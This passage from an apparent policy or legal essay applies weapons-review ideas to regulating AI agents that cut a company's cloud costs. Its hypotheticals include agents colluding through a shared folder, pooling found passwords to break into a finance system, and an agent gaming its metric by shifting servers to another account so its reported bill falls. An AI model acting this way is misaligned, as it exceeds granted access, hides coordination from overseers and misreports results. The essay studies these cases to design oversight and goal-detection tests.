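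Limits on time and area are the easiest to apply to an AI agent. The company can confine the agent to certain accounts, stop it on Friday and deny it access to backups. These limits can be firmer than a drone's, because the cloud provider's computers can block a forbidden command. A drone that has lost its link stays inside its 20 square kilometres only if its own software works.

The limit on the number of engagements may be more useful here than it was in Geneva. If the agent mistakes a type of archive disk for an unused one, a limit of ten deletions a day means it destroys ten disks, not four hundred, before someone can check. Approval before risky steps, Feng's fourth level, is also easier here than in air defence, because deleting a backup can wait until morning.

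A drone's mission parameters are mostly targets, place and time, but for the agent the rule on mission parameters should also cover its permissions, its tools and any other agents it recruits. The test of a material change still works, because an inspector can ask whether the manager might have refused to start the agent on the new terms. Companies already log permissions routinely, so the necessary records often exist.

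The deactivation test for weapons applies only partly to AI agents. Switching off an agent doesn't stop a script it left running, and stopping both doesn't restore a backup it deleted. An order to stop would have to reach everything the agent had started, which would require a record of what it started.

Review before use works less well for AI agents than for weapons. Testers could run the agent in 300 simulated companies, but the results would be weak evidence about next month's version with new tools. Testers would also need to know what counts as a failure, and while they can count a weapon's strikes on the wrong vehicle, nobody has a list of wrong subgoals. Weapons lawyers also know that a T-72 tank is nearly always a military objective. The law has no such category for unused disks, and whether a disk matters depends on what someone once stored on it.

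Oversight during use would fill some of this gap, and the EU AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. An agent that cuts an ordinary company's cloud bill probably isn't high-risk, because the Act mainly limits that category to listed uses and certain regulated products.

### Many agents acting together

Suppose the company instead gives each of its forty departments a cost-cutting agent and intends to keep the agents separate. The agents find a shared folder and start leaving each other messages there. Thirty of them pool the passwords they have found and break into the finance department's system, which none of them could have entered alone. The other ten only read the messages.

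Anyone applying a capability test to this case must first decide what counts as the system. If it is a single agent, a review of that agent alone would find it unable to do what the group did. If it is everything "operating together", the phrase in paragraph 25, it includes agents that the company set up as separate. Sari warned that the combination that counts as a weapon may not be fixed in advance, but in the networks he describes, people connect the sensors and launchers, whereas in this case the agents made the connection.

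Specifying what data a network may accept works for a brigade's radars, but a specification can't cover a channel that nobody knows about. The rule on self-change works better if opening a new channel counts as a change of parameters, because each agent that used the folder would then have broken the rule, whether or not it joined the break-in. Investigators could also use the logs to draw the boundary afterwards, including every agent whose messages contributed to the break-in. This would help a court decide what happened, but it would be too late for a licensing authority.

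The boundary could also be drawn around agents that share a goal. Perhaps the thirty agents broke in to find out how the finance department would measure their savings. The group would then include the agents that worked towards that outcome and would have changed their plans together if the break-in had stopped serving it, but not those that only read the messages. A purely technical map of connections would not show this group. Drawing the boundary this way is difficult because an investigator has to establish the goal first, and the evidence for the goal comes from the agents inside the boundary.

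### An unintended outcome within permitted limits

Suppose the company goes back to a single agent, which discovers an easier way to succeed. It moves some servers to the research department's account, which it can also access. The bill its manager sees falls by $40,000, but the company spends as much as before. The agent has kept to its accounts, its deadline and its permitted tools. A capability test gives the same result as the week before, because the agent could always move servers, and a comparison of its parameters shows no change.

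Under a goal-based definition, this is the central fact about the agent. In European terms, its objective has become a lower reported bill, while its intended purpose is still to save money. An inspector could test this as Kenton and colleagues suggest, by changing what the agent's actions achieve. The inspector would tell the agent that the manager's report now includes the research account. If the agent stops moving servers there and looks for real savings, it was probably moving them to lower the reported bill. If it keeps moving them, another explanation is more likely, such as a habit from its training.

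MacDermott's measure can quantify this. Suppose testers offer the agent 100 choices between lowering the real bill and lowering only the reported one, and it lowers only the reported one 80 times. It scores 0.19 for pursuing the reported bill, the same as the mouse with its cheese. It also scores 0.19 for the real bill, because the basic measure counts consistently avoiding an outcome as highly as seeking it. MacDermott and colleagues mention a version that gives avoidance a negative score, which an inspector would need here.

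Both tests require someone to suspect already that the agent is pursuing the reported bill. MacDermott and colleagues extended their measure to cases where the goal is unknown, such as a content recommender that may be trying to influence its users' preferences in some unidentified way. The extended method searches a chosen range of goals for the one that best predicts the behaviour. A wider range makes it easier to find a goal that nobody thought of, but also one that fits by accident, so an inspector would have to check the result on choices the agent had not yet faced.
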